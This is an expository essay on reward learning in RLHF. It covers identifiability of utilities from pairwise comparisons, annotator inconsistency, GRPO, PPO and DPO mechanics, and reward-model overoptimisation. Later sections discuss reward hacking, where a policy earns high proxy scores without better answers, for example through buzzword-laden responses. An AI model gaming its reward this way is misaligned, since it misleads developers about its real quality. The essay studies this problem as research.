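Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. A policy can either produce B for certain or take a gamble that gives A with probability 9% and C with probability 91%. With B's utility set to 0, the gamble's average utility is

$$\text{logistic: } 0.09 \times 4.60 - 0.91 \times 0.41 \approx +0.04, \qquad \text{probit: } 0.09 \times 2.33 - 0.91 \times 0.25 \approx -0.02.$$

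The gamble is better than B under the logistic link, where the two tie at an 8.1% chance of A, and worse under the probit link, where they tie at 9.8%. Comparing A with C would hardly help decide between the links, because the logistic link predicts that A wins 99.3% of the time and the probit link predicts 99.5%. It would take several thousand comparisons to tell these apart.

In Lemma 2 of *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove the stronger result that the best policy can be impossible to determine when the link function is unknown, even with only two candidate links and every comparison probability known exactly. In their example, outcome $s_1$ beats $s_2$ with probability 0.7, $s_2$ beats $s_3$ with probability 0.8, and $s_1$ beats $s_3$ with probability 0.903. A logistic link fits these probabilities if $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ have utilities of 0.847,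 0 and −1.386. A link made of straight lines, with a bend at a utility gap of 0.3, fits them equally well with utilities of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. One action always leads to $s_2$, and another leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.61 and otherwise to $s_3$. Since $s_2$ has utility 0 under both links, the first action is better under the logistic link, where the second averages −0.02, but worse under the other link, where the second averages 0.005. The printed proof swaps the probabilities of $s_1$ and $s_3$, apparently by mistake, since the first action would then be better under both links.

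The example depends on having only three outcomes. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that a rich enough set of comparisons determines utility up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, even if the link is unknown. For example, if each response in a long series beats the next 55% of the time, the utility gaps between neighbors are equal whatever the link is, so the number of steps between two responses measures the difference in their utilities. This requires many responses with finely spaced utilities, and the same link for every pair. If some pairs are harder to judge for reasons unrelated to utility, the same 55% win rate can reflect different utility gaps.

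Kallus also tested how a wrong link affects performance. One of the methods was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy without a separate reward model. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons each, DPO did well when the true link was logistic and worse the further the link departed from that, while the best of the methods that estimate the link did well throughout. A small experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B showed the same decline for DPO, though the methods that estimate the link were less stable there. Kallus generated all these preferences from a known reward, so the results show the effect of a wrong link but not how far real annotators depart from the logistic one.

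### Perfectly consistent annotators reveal less

Lemma 3 in Wang and colleagues' paper covers annotators who never make a mistake. Suppose $s_1$ always beats $s_2$, $s_2$ always beats $s_3$, and $s_1$ always beats $s_3$. Utilities of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these results, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between $s_1$ and $s_3$ averages −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second, so the comparisons can't show whether the gamble is better than $s_2$, whose utility is 0 in both.

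A little noise makes comparisons more informative. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that noisy comparisons of the Bradley–Terry kind reveal the relative sizes of gaps in utility (cardinal information), while noiseless ones reveal only the order. The sizes are inferred from annotators' errors using an assumed relationship between errors and gaps, so they will be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

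Annotators could also supply the missing information by judging decisions instead of outcomes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with an even chance of gaining $r_{\text{win}}$ or losing 10. The risky action is better on average only if $r_{\text{win}}$ is above 10. An annotator who compares outcomes without error will rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether $r_{\text{win}}$ is 1 or 1,000. If the annotator instead compares how far each decision fell short of the best one available (its regret), they will prefer the risky action only when $r_{\text{win}}$ is above 10, and will do so even if the gamble then fails.

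### Does inconsistency measure strength of preference?

Economists have another way to put utilities on a scale, which doesn't depend on mistakes. They define von Neumann–Morgenstern utility by choices between lotteries, options whose outcomes depend on chance. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C, B's utility is 30% of the way from C's to A's.

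This is the kind of utility that reinforcement learning needs. For each prompt, a language model is a lottery over responses, and training ranks models by their average utility. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) applies a classical theorem to show that a developer's preferences between models can be represented by average utility if and only if they are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice doesn't reverse the preference. The utility is then unique up to one scale factor shared by all prompts and an additive constant for each prompt.

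A Bradley–Terry score has the same form, but the gaps between scores come from error rates. In the 75% example, B scores halfway between A and C, so a policy that always answers B gets the same expected score as one that tosses a coin between A and C, though no annotator judged the two policies equal. If A is the right dose of a medicine, B is advice to ask a pharmacist, and C is a dangerous dose that people without medical training often fail to recognise, the win rates would partly reflect what the annotators didn't know. Anyone who knew C was dangerous would refuse the coin toss.

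In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

They also prove that no algorithm given only which response is better can always select the model the developer would prefer. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another on a prompt about style. Two developers could agree on which response is better for each prompt but prefer different models because they weigh the prompts differently. Their comparisons would be identical, so an algorithm would have to choose the same model for both developers. The proof assumes noiseless labels, so it extends the problem in Lemma 3 to trade-offs between prompts. Noisy labels can get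 around this limit only if the noise reflects how much each comparison matters, and the spelling example suggests that it often doesn't.

One remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such values and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In the most direct test, annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the money values favoured the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the money values favoured the preferred model 91.7% of the time. In ordinary training on the full dataset, the two methods matched annotators' choices about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each choice was weighted by the amount an annotator would pay,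 the gap was larger, with 56.7% for the money values and 52.8% for DPO. Training on the money values did worse on matters of style.

Some of Whitfill and Slocum's evidence against the Bradley–Terry model is weaker. The model describes the errors people make about a given pair, not how gaps are distributed across pairs. It is therefore compatible with their finding that the money values have a more peaked distribution than the logistic, which they take to contradict it. The annotators also never paid anything, and the amounts they stated may differ from what they would spend.

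*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) raises a related problem: win rates mix utility with how closely annotators read and with what they choose by default. It writes the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij},$$

where $v$ is the true utility, $\beta_{ij}$ is the attention the annotator pays to the pair and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency, such as picking the longer response. A 75% win rate gives log-odds of 1.10. This could mean a gap of 1.10 and full attention, a gap of 2.20 and half attention, or no gap at all and a habit of picking longer responses. For any utilities whatever, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly, and neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model can rule them out. That is unsurprising when every pair can have its own default, since the model then has at least as many free parameters as win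 rates. The more useful result is what happens without defaults. Attention alone can stretch or shrink a gap but can't reverse it, so any utilities that agree with the majority on each pair will fit. The order survives and the sizes do not.

### When order is enough

Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks responses. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes several responses and the system returns the one with the highest score, so any utility function that ranks them correctly leads to the same choice. The same is true of a bandit problem in which the policy can put all its probability on the best response. Sun and colleagues therefore propose *order consistency* as the goal of reward modelling, meaning that the learned utility should rank the truly better of any two responses higher. One method they suggest replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with an ordinary classifier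 trained to predict whether a single response won its comparison. The classifier's output, on the log-odds scale, is used as the score.

The sizes of utility differences matter when training has to trade one thing for another. An agent that calls outside tools chooses actions whose results are uncertain, as in the lemmas. Even training a chatbot involves trade-offs between prompts, because one network answers all of them. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. Whether that trade-off was good depends on how much the improvements were worth. Most training also penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, so the algorithm has to weigh each gain in utility against the penalty.

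Multiplying every utility by the same number is less of a problem, since developers can adjust the weight of the penalty to compensate. Kallus shows that if they instead set a fixed limit on how far the policy may move, the common scale makes no difference. Neither approach corrects a function that stretches some differences in utility more than others. Kallus also finds that knowing only which response is better in each pair generally isn't enough to determine the best policy under such a limit. A policy trained on that information alone is optimal for some utility function that ranks the responses correctly, but that function may not be the true one.

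GRPO discards some of the scale of the rewards, because it divides the scores in each group of responses to a prompt by their standard deviation. Two responses that score 100 and 0 get advantages of +1 and −1, and so do two that score 0.2 and 0. Even if a reward model measured the importance of a medical error correctly, this step would remove much of the difference in scale between prompts.

### Do annotations record preferences at all?

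So far we have assumed that annotators have a utility in mind and perceive it with error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Drawing on decades of research on surveys and decision-making, they argue that people often answer questions they have no opinion on ("non-attitudes"), or form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Their answers can then change when the question is repeated or reworded.

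The same person can give very different scores to near-identical items, as two datasets of human ratings on a 100-point scale show. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, the same person's scores for near-identical items differed by 15 points or more in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, this happened in 36% of 673 pairs of similar prompts. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

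These are ratings rather than comparisons, and someone who rates a greeting 10 and then 100 might still choose consistently between two greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct, and that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned about questions of values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or harmful. The PluriHarms result is also based on only seven pairs of prompts, four of which differed in how harmful they were.

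Non-attitudes that produce random answers shrink the fitted gaps between responses but keep their order. If 20% of answers are coin flips, a response that everyone with an opinion prefers will win 90% of the time, and the fitted gap will be 2.20 instead of growing without limit. Constructed preferences can also be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that if an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it is defensible to treat this as a weak preference. The main problem is answers that are systematically biased by things the model should not learn, such as wording or the order in which responses appear.

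In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. And consistent ratings aren't necessarily correct. But the result shows that verdicts can depend on which annotators a developer keeps.

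Order consistency offers a partial reply, since a useful ranking requires much less than a true utility. Sun and colleagues assume no particular link, only that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, and more often as the gap in utility grows. Under this condition, they prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with the annotations will also mostly agree with the true order. But the guarantee is weak. By their bound, a model that matches 99% of annotations is guaranteed to order only about 60% of pairs correctly, and even that requires a further condition on how reliable the annotators are. Real annotations are too noisy for a model to match 99% of them. In one of the paper's examples, where utilities vary about as much as the annotators' noise, annotators label only 67% of pairs correctly.

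Ghafouri and colleagues also question the condition itself. If annotators favour longer responses or react to wording, most of them may pick the worse response in some pairs, and more data will only make the reward model more confident in the wrong order. They recommend repeating some items, varying their wording and shuffling their order to find out where this happens. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting the unstable answers would produce a better reward model.

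## Why a scalar utility lets standard algorithms run

A utility function with uncertain gaps and some mistakes in its ranking may seem a poor thing to maximise. Developers maximise it anyway, because it has the form that reinforcement learning algorithms already accept. Their case rests on four claims:

1. To improve a policy, an algorithm needs a number for each response the policy samples.
2. A learned utility function supplies that number, even for responses no annotator has judged.
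3. Existing algorithms can therefore learn from comparisons without modification.
4. The learned utility is accurate enough that maximising it produces better responses.

The first three hold up fairly well, but the fourth holds only within limits that researchers are still working out.

### Where the number enters the update

Policy-gradient algorithms make sampled tokens more or less likely in proportion to a number, which Lambert calls $\Psi$. This number can be the total return or an advantage. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it and how they limit each update.

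The rule follows from adjusting the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average utility of the responses to a prompt:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, U(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, U(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns the gradient of expected utility into an average under the policy. There are too many possible responses to compute this average exactly, but a sample can estimate it. The program draws some responses, multiplies each one's score $U$ by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the results. It never needs the gradient of $U$, so the score could come from a neural network, a program that checks answers, or a person typing in numbers.

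A single comparison also yields a number, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which an algorithm could use as $\Psi$. But that number depends on the other response, since beating a bad response means less than beating a good one. A utility function gives each response a number that doesn't depend on what it is compared with. Methods that train on win probabilities don't need a utility function, but they do need a different definition of the best policy.

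### Three algorithms and one group of responses

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the reward model gives them utilities of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If we use these numbers directly as $\Psi$, the update pushes up the probability of all four responses, with the strongest push on the best one. This update is correct on average over many samples, but very noisy in a group of four.

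REINFORCE, the oldest of the common algorithms, reduces the noise by subtracting a baseline. With the group's mean of 1 as the baseline, the four scores become 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Strictly, a baseline must not depend on the response it is applied to, but the group mean includes that response's own score. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) therefore uses the average score of the other three responses as each response's baseline.

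GRPO keeps the group mean as its baseline and also divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{U_i - \text{mean}(U_1, \ldots, U_G)}{\text{std}(U_1, \ldots, U_G)}.$$

The squared deviations here are 1, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.375, so the standard deviation is about 0.61.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| REINFORCE, group mean as baseline | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
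| RLOO | 1.33 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| GRPO | 1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| RLOO, every utility times ten | 13.3 | 0 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| GRPO, every utility times ten | 1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group, so multiplying every utility by ten changes nothing. This is convenient because comparisons don't determine the scale of the utilities. However, the division can give too much weight to groups with nearly equal scores. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops it, and Lambert shows that the resulting advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor. The drawback is that hard prompts, where only one sample in the group succeeds, count for less.

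PPO adds a limit on how far each update can go. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving updates once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled, and one with a negative advantage stops once it is less than 0.8 times as likely. Developers can then take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, usually up to four, while keeping the policy close to the one that generated them. PPO gets its baseline from a value network, usually another copy of the language model, so training needs four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. GRPO saves memory by leaving out the value network.

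These formulas don't require the reward to come from human judgements. Before PPO was applied to language models, it was used to train OpenAI Five, a system that mastered the video game Dota 2 using rewards from the game. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, a language model marks each report from 0 to 4 on a list of criteria. The program averages the marks, adds scores for format, citations and searching, and passes the total to standard GRPO. The third claim is therefore right about the code, since developers can replace the source of the number and keep the rest.

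### What the policy aims for under a KL penalty

Most RLHF also applies the KL penalty. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the objective for one prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, U(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average amount by which a response's log-probability under the policy exceeds its log-probability under the reference model, taken over responses drawn from the policy.

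The best policy has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{U(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $U(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$\lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

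The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Suppose the four responses above are the only possible ones, and the reference model gives each a probability of 25%. With $\lambda = 1$, the optimal policy produces them 55%, 20%, 12% and 12% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it produces them 81%, 11%, 4% and 4% of the time. The policy depends on $U$ and $\lambda$ only through the ratio $U/\lambda$, so making the utilities larger has the same effect as making $\lambda$ smaller. If every utility is ten times larger and $\lambda$ stays at 1, the policy gives the first response more than 99.99% of the time.

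In this formula, $\lambda = 1$ roughly means that the policy favors one response over another as strongly as the annotators did. If annotators prefer A to B three times out of four, the Bradley–Terry gap is 1.10, and $e^{1.10}$ is about 3, so a policy that started with equal probabilities for the two will produce A three times as often as B. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the policy favor A more strongly than the annotators did.

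GRPO aims at a slightly different policy because it divides the advantages, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation $s$. If we treat $s$ as fixed, maximising $U/s$ minus $\lambda$ times the divergence is the same as maximising $U$ minus $\lambda s$ times the divergence. The penalty is therefore heavier for prompts whose responses vary more in utility. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models switch the penalty off, which removes this effect.

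### DPO drops the reward model and keeps the utility

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same optimum in reverse. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it disappears when we subtract the utilities of two responses. As Liu, Shi and Sun show in their derivation, the Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

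DPO substitutes the language model for $\pi^*$ and adjusts its parameters to maximize the probability of the recorded comparisons. Its loss is the reward model's loss with $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. Training doesn't require sampling from the language model or using a policy gradient.

DPO still relies on a scalar utility, which is implicit in the policy's probabilities. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the optimal policy gives the first two responses probabilities of 0.551 and 0.203. The logarithm of their ratio is 1, which is the gap between their utilities of 2 and 1. If no scalar utility fits the comparisons, or if the link is not logistic, DPO has the same problem as a reward model, because it replaces the reinforcement learning step but keeps the same assumption about preferences.

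In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe ordinary RLHF as making two approximations. It replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each response, and it relies on the reward model to generalise to responses outside its training data. They say that DPO keeps the first approximation and removes the second. This overstates the change, because a policy trained with DPO still has to generalise from the recorded responses to the ones it will write, and nothing scores those new responses during training. They also report a theorem consistent with this point: to be sure of finding the best policy, offline methods such as DPO need data covering the responses of every policy, while methods that sample as they train need data covering only the best policy's responses.

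DPO's penalty is also less reliable, because its derivation assumes that the policy has reached the optimum and nothing enforces the penalty before then. A response usually appears in only one comparison, and the loss on that comparison keeps falling as the winner's probability grows relative to the loser's, whatever the value of $\lambda$. A reward model can also exaggerate the gap between the two responses, but training on its rewards still explicitly penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that a separate reward model can be the better choice when comparisons are scarce or the preference model is wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy network can represent the preferences well.

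### How far a few comparisons go

The second claim is about scoring responses that nobody has judged, and early results made it credible. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people about less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. On simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons generated from the true reward, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward itself, perhaps because the learned reward gave more helpful guidance along the way. On Atari, agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games and fell short on others. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no one had written a reward function, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

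The InstructGPT paper brought the same idea to general-purpose language models in 2022. Annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the learned utility, because InstructGPT was also trained on worked examples. But the models trained with PPO also did better than models trained only on those examples.

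Developers now combine learned rewards with other kinds of score. The technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) describes a stage of general reinforcement learning with three sources of reward: fixed rules, a language model that compares each response with a reference answer, and a reward model fitted to human preferences. The reward model handles open-ended requests that have no reference answer. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1 (2025) describes a more cautious use of preference-based rewards. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used these rewards only in the final 400, because the developers found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, where the policy earns high scores without giving better answers. Liu, Shi and Sun expect developers to keep using learned rewards alongside other scores, because verifiers do not measure helpfulness or tone.

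### Asking people only when the candidates disagree

These are experimental results, and they don't show that the conversion works in general. Wang and colleagues prove that it does under stated conditions. They put an interface between the annotators and any reinforcement learning algorithm that expects rewards. The interface keeps a set of candidate utility functions, which at the start contains every function the designer considers possible. It also runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory $\tau_0$ as a fixed point of comparison. When the algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory $\tau$, the interface does the following:

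1. If it has scored $\tau$ before, it returns the same number.
2. Otherwise it checks how much the remaining candidates disagree about $U(\tau) - U(\tau_0)$. If they all agree to within a tolerance $2\epsilon_0$, it returns the value from any one of them and asks nobody.
3. If they disagree by more, annotators compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ a total of $m$ times. The interface converts the win rate into a utility gap through the link function and returns that gap as the reward.
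4. It adds the result to its records and discards every candidate that fits the records badly.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.2, and the remaining candidates place $\tau$ between 0.9 and 1.4 above $\tau_0$. This spread of 0.5 exceeds the tolerance, so the interface requests comparisons between $\tau$ and $\tau_0$. If $\tau$ wins 75% of them, the logistic link gives a difference of 1.10, and the interface discards candidates far from that value. Later trajectories that resemble $\tau$ may then need no comparisons. The algorithm receives only rewards, all measured from $\tau_0$.

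Theorem 4 gives the guarantee. Let $C$ be the number of samples that the algorithm needs to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best when it has true rewards. Suppose it still succeeds when every reward is wrong by up to $g(\epsilon)$. With the interface, it finds an equally good policy with the same $C$ samples and about

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}$$

comparisons, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the eluder dimension of the set of candidates, roughly the number of times one can be badly surprised before identifying the right function. The sample count $C$ does not appear in the formula. An algorithm that needs a great deal of experience doesn't need more of the annotators' time for that reason.

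The theorem has two main conditions. The true utility function must be among the candidates, and the designer must know the link function, whose slope must be at least $\alpha > 0$ over the whole range of possible gaps. The paper's Lemmas 2 and 3 show that without the second condition, the best policy can be impossible to identify.

The second condition can make the bound very large. The logistic curve is almost flat for large gaps in utility, so its minimum slope shrinks exponentially as the range of utilities grows. The factor $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26 if gaps never exceed 1, but nearly 500 million if they can reach 10. This is only an upper bound, so the true requirement may be far lower.

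The number of comparisons also depends on how well the algorithm tolerates errors in the reward. Some algorithms tolerate them well, including those for problems with a small table of states and actions. For the rest, Wang and colleagues offer a generic conversion that makes any algorithm tolerate errors of order $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of samples it needs. With this conversion, the number of comparisons grows with $C^2$, so it again depends on the sample count. Even in the tabular case, the bound on comparisons is usually larger than the bound on episodes. The theorem separates human effort from the algorithm's use of experience, but it does not show that the effort is small.

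The third claim is therefore true in theory as well as in code, but running an algorithm unchanged may take many more comparisons than adapting it. Wang and colleagues also rewrote one algorithm to use the comparisons directly, and the number of comparisons it needed then grew linearly rather than cubically with the complexity of the reward functions.

InstructGPT's developers learned a full reward function before running reinforcement learning. Without a good dataset to begin with, this approach requires someone to gather examples of all the behaviour that might matter, which can be as hard as the original problem. The interface instead leaves that exploration to the algorithm and queries people about whatever the algorithm finds. An ordinary reward model has no set of candidates to consult, and it returns a number for every response, including responses unlike anything in its training data.

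### What happens when a policy maximises the estimate

Choosing responses with high learned utility also favours responses whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose the learned utility is the true utility plus an independent error, and that the true utility and the error follow bell curves with equal spread. If a response scores 2 above the mean, its true utility is on average only 1 above the mean. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that with errors of this kind, more optimisation always raises true utility, but by less than the scores suggest.

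"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true measure of quality, because using people would have taken too many judgements. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the policies' gold scores.

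It rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves described the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain from best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and falls back to zero at $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

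Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so in this set-up it worked like ending the training run sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ does for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

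Liu, Shi and Sun explain why a reward model can pass its tests but fail when a policy is optimised against it. The tests measure average error on responses like the ones annotators compared. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses with unusually high scores. These responses may have been rare or absent in the data, and some score highly because the reward model is wrong.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on the problem of picking the best of many random draws. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean. A policy that may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point can do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ responses. And $M$ comparisons carry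 information about at most $2M$ responses, of which only a fraction $p$ may be relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true utility therefore cannot exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, 300,000 comparisons give a ceiling of about 4.2$\sigma$, which a policy reaches at a divergence of about 8.7. Ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling to only 4.7$\sigma$ and justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

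The experiments tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to $\sqrt{\log M}$ to tell which was right. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$ when the labels had no noise. Logarithmic growth therefore looks well supported, but the exact form looks less certain. The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighted samples, and did not test human labels or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

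In this theory, the gain levels off and need not fall. This guarantee assumes that the proxy scores each response by its expected utility given all the comparisons. Such a proxy gives an unfamiliar response an average score, because nothing is known about it, and maximising that score is safe. In practice, however, a neural network fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss may give an unfamiliar response a very high score.

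### What a single score hides

A score of 2 may rest on thousands of similar comparisons or on almost none, and training uses it the same way in either case. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and repeated buzzwords wrongly scores 20. That error raises the group's mean to 9, so GRPO gives the bad answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15, and the update makes the good answer less likely.

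Many proposed remedies train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score that covers the usual ways of combining them:

$$\tilde{U}(x,y) = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-U(x,y)/\lambda}\big].$$

The formula averages over the plausible values of the utility, for example the scores from the different models. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, but with $\lambda = 1$ the cautious score is −0.46. A response that all ten models score at 1 has a cautious score of 1, so it ranks above the disputed response by cautious score but below it by mean. As $\lambda$ grows, the cautious score approaches the mean, and as $\lambda$ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. If the plausible values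 follow a normal distribution, the cautious score equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\lambda$.

The result is again one number per response, so PPO and GRPO can use it unchanged. Whether developers should penalize uncertainty is a separate question. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian reading of the same objective flips the sign, so that uncertainty raises the score. Someone who wants only the highest expected utility would use the mean and ignore the spread. The argument for a penalty is that the models' average is often not a reliable mean for unfamiliar responses, and training will push the policy toward responses where it is too high. This argument has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, in which a policy trained on the ordinary Bradley–Terry estimate can fail while one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds,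 provided the data cover the right responses.

Hahami and colleagues set the degree of caution equal to the weight on the KL penalty for simplicity, though they note that the two serve different purposes. They ran no experiments. They also warn, citing earlier work, that reward models in an ensemble can share failures, so if all ten models score buzzwords too highly, their agreement can be mistaken for confidence.

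Pan and colleagues instead train one reward model to predict a range of plausible scores, and GRPO then gives less weight to responses with a wide range. This shrinks the bad answer's advantage, but the good answer's advantage stays negative because their formula still subtracts the ordinary group mean. The spurious score has raised that mean to 9, and the good answer scores only 8. If, for example, the bad answer's score of 20 has a noise variance of 100 and the other three scores have 1 each, the bad answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, and the good answer's goes from −0.15 to about −0.22.

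The abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment, but the experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts ratings. On the half of the test examples where the model was most confident, it explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings on one dataset, against 52.7% for the best earlier method, and 98.5% against 95.5% on another. The method learns from numerical ratings, so it would need changes to work with comparisons.

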